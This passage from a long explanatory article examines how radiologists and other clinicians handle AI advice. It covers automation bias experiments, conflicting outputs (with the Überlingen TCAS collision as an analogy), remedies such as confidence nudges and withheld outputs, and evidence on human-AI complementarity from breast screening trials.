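| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't take in the message |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The investigators concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS would presumably have prevented it too if both crews had followed it. The two safety systems failed because the crews gave precedence to different ones.

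Both crews had some basis in the rules for what they did. The Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller the highest priority in avoiding collisions, while the design of TCAS required pilots to follow it. The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) were incomplete and partly contradictory. One FlightGlobal article noted that both crews had followed their own countries' procedures, and that ICAO let pilots use their "best judgement". Another FlightGlobal contributor read ICAO's rules as giving precedence to the controller.

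Aviation authorities had already had a warning in January 2001, when two large aircraft nearly collided over Japan after a controller's instruction conflicted with the collision-avoidance system's. People on board were injured. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how the organization then made it an explicit rule that pilots should follow the system's instruction even if a controller contradicts it, and should never maneuver in the opposite direction.

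ICAO's reasons were that the controller may not know what TCAS has told the pilots, and that the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions so that one climbs while the other descends. The rule works because everyone follows it, so TCAS doesn't have to be more accurate than a controller in every case. The investigators recommended an exception for when obeying TCAS would be too dangerous.

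Most conflicts in radiology are less dangerous than this because one person usually makes the decision. The risk is greater when different people receive different outputs. Suppose one program alerts the stroke team to a blocked artery in a patient's brain, while another alerts the radiologist to bleeding. A drug that dissolves clots could help with the blockage but make the bleeding fatal. The hospital should decide in advance that, after a bleeding alert, staff will withhold the drug until a radiologist has looked at the scan. It should also send both alerts to everyone who might act on either one. The German investigators similarly wanted TCAS instructions to go automatically to controllers, who at the time had to rely on a radio message from the pilots.

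### How people handle conflicting advice

Without a fixed rule, the human integrator has to weigh the models' answers case by case. Two sets of experiments have tested how well people do this, though neither tested clinicians. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer. Every AI was right on exactly 70% of cases.

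Three AIs were better than one on two of the three tasks. In predicting income, average accuracy rose from 70.6% with one AI to 73.7% with three. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

How far the AIs agreed had a large effect. This table covers the panels of five, and gives the share of cases in which participants who had first disagreed with the majority switched to its answer:

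| AIs' votes | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

In the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, but 60% of the time when one of the three disagreed with the other two. A single disagreement also made people less confident, which is a reason to show the radiologist the minority answer as well as the majority's.

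With a 3–2 split, participants' accuracy didn't improve significantly on any task, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to hesitation and confusion. Participants may also have had good reason to give such a narrow majority little weight. If five AIs make errors independently and each is right 70% of the time, a 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time, but a 3–2 majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single AI. A 2–1 majority is also right only 70% of the time by this calculation, yet people's accuracy did improve after seeing one, so having five explanations to read may well have made the tasks harder.

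In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied what happens when people see a second opinion next to an AI's advice. In three experiments with 428, 516 and 336 online workers, participants judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, people who always saw another worker's opinion accepted less of the AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. Their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Results were much the same in the second experiment, whether the researchers described the second opinion as coming from a person or another AI.

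Participants seem to have treated disagreement as a reason to distrust the AI, without working out which opinion was right. Where the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, people accepted wrong advice about 12 percentage points less often and rejected correct advice about 6 points more often. With changes of that size, a second opinion improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about two-thirds of the time.

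If radiologists behaved similarly, a second program would be most useful for checking the first program's flags for rare conditions, since most of those flags are false alarms. It would be less useful on scans the first program didn't flag, where the first program is nearly always right.

In the third experiment, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for it, and most never did. The 31 people who asked at least once, and whose second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, accepted 47% of the wrong advice, compared with 61% for similar people without that option. They didn't reject significantly more correct advice. The group was small, but the result suggests letting radiologists call up a second program's opinion when they have doubts, instead of always displaying it.

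People who asked for opinions that mostly disagreed with the AI rejected more of its correct advice, but those opinions were poor. The published agreement rates imply that they were right on only about 42% of the reviews, which is worse than chance, while the opinions that mostly agreed with the AI were right on about 72%. A hospital choosing a second program should therefore look for one that is accurate, not just different from the first.

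## How often do people follow wrong machine advice?

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a radiologist reports a tear in the aorta because a program flagged one. An omission error is missing something because the machine missed it, as when a radiologist passes quickly over a tumor that the program left unmarked. Estimates of how often people make these errors range from under 10% to about 80%. The estimates vary partly because tasks and people differ, and partly because researchers count different things.

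### From the cockpit to the clinic

Much of the early research concerned aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, watching gauges and a map while keeping a symbol on a moving target. Half had an automated aid that announced events needing a response, but it failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

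The aid also gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that it was imperfect and that the gauges were always right, but they followed an average of 3.92 of the six. Even so, the group with the aid responded correctly about 89% of the time overall, compared with 84% for the group without it.

Both groups faced the same unannounced events, so the aid must explain the difference in omission errors. Commission errors are harder to measure because nobody can follow an instruction they never received. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found a way around this. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe a list of medicines in nine scenarios, each with one dangerous prescription. The students had correct alerts in some scenarios and none in others. In the rest, the system missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one.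 The table gives the share of scenarios with each error:

| Alerts | Student missed the dangerous prescription | Student rejected a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The first row shows that students missed nearly half of the dangerous prescriptions on their own, so the system accounts for only part of the 77.8% miss rate. The wrong alerts added about 29 percentage points to the misses and 57 points to the needless rejections.

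The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and a reliable drug reference was available on the same screen. Interruptions and longer scenarios made no significant difference, although many human-factors researchers had thought that automation bias arises only when people do several tasks at once. Failing to check is only part of the explanation, because earlier studies had found that some people look at all the relevant information and still make the error.

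### Agreeing with a wrong output and being misled by it

A person who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without an AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of them (77.5%). In 81 of those 93 readings, the same pathologist was also wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 the pathologist was right without it.

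So 77.5% overstates the AI's influence. Twelve out of 120, or 10%, probably understates it, because in most of those readings the pathologist was wrong even without the AI. The pathologists had been right alone in at most 39 of the 120, and with the AI they got at least 31% of those wrong.

Some studies report only the share of answers that change from right to wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate at a rate of about 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent.

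Such low rates can be misleading if we apply them to a radiologist who sees the program's flag before the scan. That radiologist has no earlier opinion to overturn, so researchers have to estimate what they would have thought without the flag.

### Doctors trained to use AI

Doctors trained to use AI can still follow its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered prompting large language models and evaluating their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on each. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

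Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged a score of 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

These averages appear to cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger. The age of the model matters little because the researchers planted the errors.

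The result may show only the effect of false information in general. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might mislead a doctor just as badly, without any automation bias.

The trial can't show whether deference to the machine contributed to the loss, because both groups believed their advice came from ChatGPT. Another group would need to receive the same wrong recommendations, word for word, presented as a colleague's opinion. If that group scored as low as the group that received them as ChatGPT's advice, the false content would be enough to explain the loss. If it scored higher, some of the loss would come from deference to the machine.

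A comparison with physicians who received no advice would show how much of the 14-point drop is harm from wrong advice, since some of it may only reflect the lack of the help that correct advice gave the controls. Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes the drop as relative to unassisted physicians, but the controls had ChatGPT's error-free recommendations.

An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues came close to testing the objection. Humans wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice made accuracy significantly worse under either label. This supports the objection, at least for commission errors.

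Omission errors are harder to explain as the effect of false information, because a program that misses a tumor displays nothing false about it. If we treat the missing alert as a false all-clear, the right comparison is with a human colleague who overlooks the same tumors.

The harm to the patient is the same under either explanation, but the remedy may differ. If doctors defer to machines in particular, warning them about machines could help. If any plausible false statement misleads them, keeping false statements from reaching them, or having them form an opinion before they see the advice, is more important.

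### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The best-known imaging experiment dates from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that radiologists graded correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

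| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The table also has no column for readings without a suggestion. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to grade anyway, so the drop from about 80% to 20% is an upper estimate of the harm.

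A newer experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial program. The researchers chose the cases to include 14 cancers that the program had missed and 14 of its false alarms.

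On cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it. They also looked at these images slightly less actively, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. But on the program's false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The program seems to have caused omission errors without causing more commission errors.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone. The AI program also marked areas on it, but with scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100, and just two readers marked anything when they saw those scores. The researchers counted the program's marks as false alarms, but the readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance.

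Part of the result could also be explained if the readers had become less willing to call women back for more tests, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The reading without AI always came first, so some of this change may have had nothing to do with the program. Still, the large drop on cancers the program missed fits with automation bias, which *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says is reportedly strongest when a machine calls a case normal.

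False alarms from AI mislead less experienced readers of medical scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without the AI.

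### The 650 chest CTs

Radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital seem to have behaved very differently in their ordinary work. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared their reports on 650 consecutive scans with the output of an FDA-cleared program that finds and measures lung nodules. The eighteen chest specialists who wrote the reports had full access to the program's output. The reports and the program agreed completely on 104 scans (16%) and differed on 546 (84%). A senior radiologist reviewed those 546 and sided with the original report in all but two.

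On 206 scans, the differences concerned only minor nodules or details that wouldn't affect a patient's care. The researchers judged that the differences on the other 340 could matter, but they seem to have applied this category loosely. Their examples include missed nodules of 2 and 4 mm, although their definition generally required a solid nodule to measure at least 6 mm.

The senior radiologist's near-total agreement with the reports is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the radiologist could see which answers came from the reports and which from the program, and had the same specialty as the people who wrote the reports. A reviewer who didn't know the source of each answer might have sided with the program more often.

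The study could also have missed omission errors, because the reviewer looked only at scans on which the report and the program differed. A nodule that both missed would count as agreement. But even if all 104 agreements were shared mistakes, and the reviewer was right about the rest, the radiologists would have followed the program on only about 16% of the scans where it was wrong, far below the rates in the mammography experiments.

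The program's poor record is probably an important reason. If the reviewer was right, the program made at least one mistake on 84% of the scans, and a radiologist would soon learn to ignore it. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues think many of the radiologists did. Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, began their study with ten correct suggestions.

People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, so doctors may catch a smaller share of errors as programs improve. Suppose a program misreads 200 of 1,000 scans and radiologists follow 10% of those errors, producing 20 wrong reports. A better program misreads only 20 of the scans, but radiologists trust it more and follow 60% of its errors, producing 12 wrong reports. The better program is still safer, but it makes 90% fewer errors and leads to only 40% fewer wrong reports.

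Users also defer more to a program when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A radiologist who doubts the reported size of a nodule can measure it in seconds, but the grade given to a suspicious breast image is a judgement that no measurement can confirm.

The advice in experiments is also wrong unusually often. It was wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases for Dratsch's radiologists and in half of the cases for Qazi's treatment group. Participants who see many errors may become suspicious, so the experiments could understate how often people follow wrong advice from a good program, whose errors are rare. But participants don't treat a real patient or sign a real report, which could make them less careful than they are at work.

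Responsibility for real patients doesn't always prevent these errors, though. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of computer-read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Clinicians accepted the computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Studies of ordinary practice are hard to interpret because doctors can also decide when to use a program. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. A simple comparison of readings with and without AI would therefore have compared different kinds of patients.

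### Which remedies work?

Some of the most direct evidence concerns confidence signals. A 2026 randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a nudge, a change in how information is presented that influences people without limiting their choices. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a confidence rating for each case, shown as a red-to-green traffic light and averaged from three language models of different families.

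The doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or about as large as the loss in Qazi's first trial. The trial tested the nudge's two parts together, so we can't tell which one helped. The average score also doesn't show whether the traffic light made doctors doubt correct advice. Only doctors registered in Pakistan could take part, according to the trial's entry on DecenTrialz.

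The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to detect. The researchers put them into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no reason to expect the three rating models to make them too. On their own, language models make many of the same mistakes, and a mistake common to all four could get a green light. A confidence signal is useful only to the extent that its source is wrong in different cases from the advice it rates.

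Training seems to reduce some errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who learned about automation bias made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after the usual instructions, but omission errors did not fall. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one or adding a second crew member. Qazi reports that a structured AI literacy course raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points in a separate trial, but the doctors in the automation-bias trial had also taken such a course, so training can evidently help doctors use AI well and still leave them open to its errors.

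In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends reading the images before opening the AI's output and calls this the cheapest available protection. It makes particular sense against omission errors, because the radiologist finishes searching before the lack of an AI flag can lead them to stop early. It would also give the hospital a record of the radiologist's first opinion, which it could use to count how often wrong outputs lead radiologists to change correct answers.

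There is little direct evidence that people resist wrong advice better when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. Junior specialists in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and still occasionally changed a right answer to a wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first and as a second opinion. That result concerns overall performance, so it doesn't show which order protects better against wrong advice. Researchers are testing whether radiologists should see the AI's output immediately or only on request, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

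Explanations have a worse record. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2023 experiment in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing the basis for the AI's answer did not remove the harm. An explanation can even increase trust in a wrong answer. A highlighted area on an image shows where the program found something, but a doctor may easily mistake it for evidence that the finding is correct.

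Feedback could plausibly help, but there is little direct evidence for it. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write a line whenever they disagree with the program. After a year, these notes would show where the program tends to fail. This would work best for commission errors, because an omission error leaves no disagreement to write down. To find omission errors, the hospital would have to trace later diagnoses back to earlier scans.

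Reminding people that they are responsible doesn't seem to be enough. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that in hiring, telling users that the final decision was theirs didn't help either.

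Companies could also change the program's threshold so that it misses less. Taib and colleagues recommend this because their readers often dismissed false alarms. The change would give readers more marks to check, and the median time per case in the study was 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 seconds with none.

### Withheld outputs and several tools at once

Another remedy is to hide outputs that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 US clinicians. They read cases of patients with severe breathing trouble, which could come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. A model scored each cause separately, and each cause had its own treatment. Some clinicians saw all three scores. For others, the researchers replaced the wrong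 scores with a message that the model "defers to you".

The results for the causes that the model got wrong were:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong scores eliminated nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Some clinicians seem to have treated a withheld score as a "no", even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean that. Alternatively, the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other causes. The experiment also tested withholding under favorable conditions, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, while real software would have to guess.

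This experiment is also the closest of the medical ones to a composite system, although one model produced all three scores. Participants in the nudge trial benefited from four language models but saw only one recommendation and a merged rating. None of these experiments gave clinicians several separate tools at once. A radiologist with several tools will see no flag from most of them on most scans, so the tendency to read a missing output as a "no" could matter more than any single false alarm.

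A direct test could give radiologists the outputs of six programs, with a correct flag removed from one of them. On some scans the other five would show no flags, and on others one of them would correctly flag a different disease. If radiologists missed the unflagged disease more often when another flag was showing, testing each program separately would underestimate the errors that the programs cause together.

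## Is the combined decision better than the best part alone?

A program that sometimes misleads a doctor can still be worth having if it helps on enough other cases. To judge the doctor and program together, we need their combined accuracy over all cases and a baseline. Researchers usually use the person working alone as the baseline, and call an improvement augmentation. Complementarity is a higher standard, which requires the person and machine together to also do better than the machine alone.

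The combined decision can be better than the best part alone only if the person knows something the machine doesn't, such as that a surgeon removed the patient's appendix ten years ago, and can tell when to use that knowledge to overrule the machine. Suppose a model is right on 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a reader is right on 80%, and the reader makes the final decision. When they disagree, the reader chooses the right answer 70% of the time, whether it was the model's or the reader's own.

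| | Cases | Model alone right | Reader alone right | Together right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 740 | 740 | 740 | 740 |
| Only the model right | 160 | 160 | 0 | 112 |
| Only the reader right | 60 | 0 | 60 | 42 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 894 |

The reader and the model together get six fewer cases right than the model alone, because the reader overrules the model correctly 42 times and wrongly 48 times. The reader does have useful knowledge, since someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 960 cases right. But always following the model would settle 160 of the 220 disagreements correctly (73%), so the pair does better than the model alone only if the reader settles more than 160 correctly. At 80%, the pair would get 916 cases right.

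### What the reviews found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The reviewers expressed every difference as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

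| Results included | Compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 |
| All | The better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | The better of people and AI | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | The better of people and AI | +0.19 (not significant) |
| People better than AI | The better of people and AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | The better of people and AI | −0.54 |

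AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, as a radiologist does when accepting or rejecting a flag. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The evidence for a gain in creation tasks is weak because only 34 results came from them.

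The last two rows are probably the most useful. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. One experiment the reviewers discuss used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people working alone were right 55% of the time. With the AI they reached 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. When classifying bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

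The same three researchers have since built a review that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the first review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most studies never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The new review covers only generative AI, so the older one is a closer match for the narrow models in radiology. The agents may also have made mistakes in selecting and reading papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

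The two reviews differ on whether explanations help. In the first, showing people an explanation of the AI's answer made no significant difference. In the second, people gained more from AI that came with explanations, but this is only a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways.

Reviews of medical imaging often look more favorable because they make the easier comparison, between readers with AI and readers without it. Zhao, Packer and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 reader studies and could combine the results of 23. With AI, readers' average sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% and their specificity from 82% to 87%. These gains are augmentation, but the review left out comparisons with AI alone, so it is unclear whether they are also complementarity, which would require readers with AI to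 outperform AI alone. There were also concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies.

### Where radiologists lose the gain

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions for complementarity in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. For each case, the radiologist saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

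The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Its AUC was 0.85, and a formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided judgements reached 0.88. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, also made the radiologists more accurate. They knew something that the AI didn't, so the first condition held.

In the second study, seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates toward the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Reading with the AI also took about 4% longer.

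Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from own reading)

Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would have b = d = 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading, so they gave the AI much too little weight. This is compatible with the experiments on automation bias, most of which measured what happens when the advice is wrong, because a radiologist can follow some bad advice and still make too little use of good advice.

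The harm came from a second mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight would only have reduced the benefit. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance. By itself, that is evidence for the condition. But suppose the radiologist can see a faint shadow that the AI usually scores above 50% when the condition is real. For this patient, 30% is then evidence against the condition, and a radiologist who ignores the overlap will raise their estimate when they should lower it. According to the researchers' estimates, the AI's output was misleading in this way in 22.5% of assessments, and seeing it made those assessments worse on average.

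Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn this into a general condition. Let v be how much a source of information could reduce the cost of errors if someone used it perfectly, and let the penalty be the cost of using it imperfectly. Complementarity then requires:

v(person and AI) − penalty > the larger of v(person) and v(AI)

If the two sources overlap a great deal, having both adds little, and double counting makes the penalty large. In the researchers' model, showing a weak AI's output to a person can then do harm even though the output contains real information. With very high overlap, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves, with no stage at which they should decide together.

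Commercial products gave similar results in a 2026 study from the Technical University of Munich. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes how five radiologists, with one to six years of experience, read X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. Each radiologist read them once without AI and once with each of four products, with at least 14 days between readings. No product consistently improved accuracy. In several radiologist-product pairings, accuracy fell for lung nodules or fluid around the lungs because the radiologist reported more false positives.

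Three of the five radiologists were faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four were more confident. The time saved is a benefit if accuracy stays the same. The added confidence is more worrying, because a radiologist who feels surer without being more accurate is worse at judging when to doubt the answer. The radiologists used one product at a time, so the study doesn't show how they would have done with all four products at once.

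### Can a better procedure help?

Poor results might come from the way people and AI exchange opinions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctor and the AI each analysed a written case, with either the doctor or the AI going first. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each proposed diagnosis and invited the doctor to discuss it.

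Doctors scored 75% using ordinary reference sources, 82% when the AI gave its opinion after theirs and 85% when it went first, though the difference between the last two was not significant. An earlier trial with the same cases and scoring found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot. The structured exchange in the newer trial may have helped, but its doctors also had more experience with AI.

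The AI alone averaged 87%. Neither group of doctors scored significantly differently from that, so the trial shows augmentation without complementarity. When the AI went second, the doctor's score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The doctors were probably at a disadvantage because the cases were written summaries, which leave out much of what a doctor might learn by examining a patient.

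When a fixed rule combines answers from people and AI, the result can be better than either achieves alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different kinds of errors. Like the formula in the radiology experiment, this suggests that the useful information is often available but gets lost when one person has to weigh it case by case.

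### Breast screening with AI

The best results from practice come from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although only a few women in every thousand have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI. According to Lund University, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images in the AI group, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

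AI support in mammography screening reduced the number of readings by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, while radiologists found 29% more cancers without more false positives. The newest follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due (or within two years of the last one).

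| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This result narrowly met the trial's goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it did not show that AI lowers the rate.

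The gain in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to patients. The table implies that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the 1.4 additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding some of them early may save lives, while others may have grown so slowly that they would never have done harm. The trial's sensitivity figures count both kinds as successes.

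The German study PRAIM was larger but not randomised. Its report, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI software, and the researchers counted an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used it. Because radiologists used the software selectively, the researchers adjusted for who read the images and for the AI's assessment.

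After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without (17.6% more, with a confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could easily be chance. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that doesn't always become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

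Neither study had a group in which AI decided alone, so they can't show whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone. Both show that radiologists with AI can find more cancers than two radiologists without it, and MASAI shows that they can do so with much less work. That comparison may matter more to a screening programme choosing what to do next year.

### Why dividing the work can succeed

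In MASAI, the AI's score determined how much human attention each examination got. In PRAIM, a radiologist first read the images without help. The software's "safety net", as its makers called it, showed an alert only if the radiologist had judged the examination normal and the AI had rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

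Dividing the work like this avoids some of the difficulty of joint judgement. A radiologist who sees every AI output has to work out in each case how much new information it contains. A programme that divides cases by a rule has to settle that question only once, using data on how often cancer occurs at each risk score, and it can test the rule before adopting it. Both reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues give some support for dividing the work. In the first, only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) was not statistically significant. In the newer review, a division of labour was associated with better results, though the researchers call this finding exploratory.

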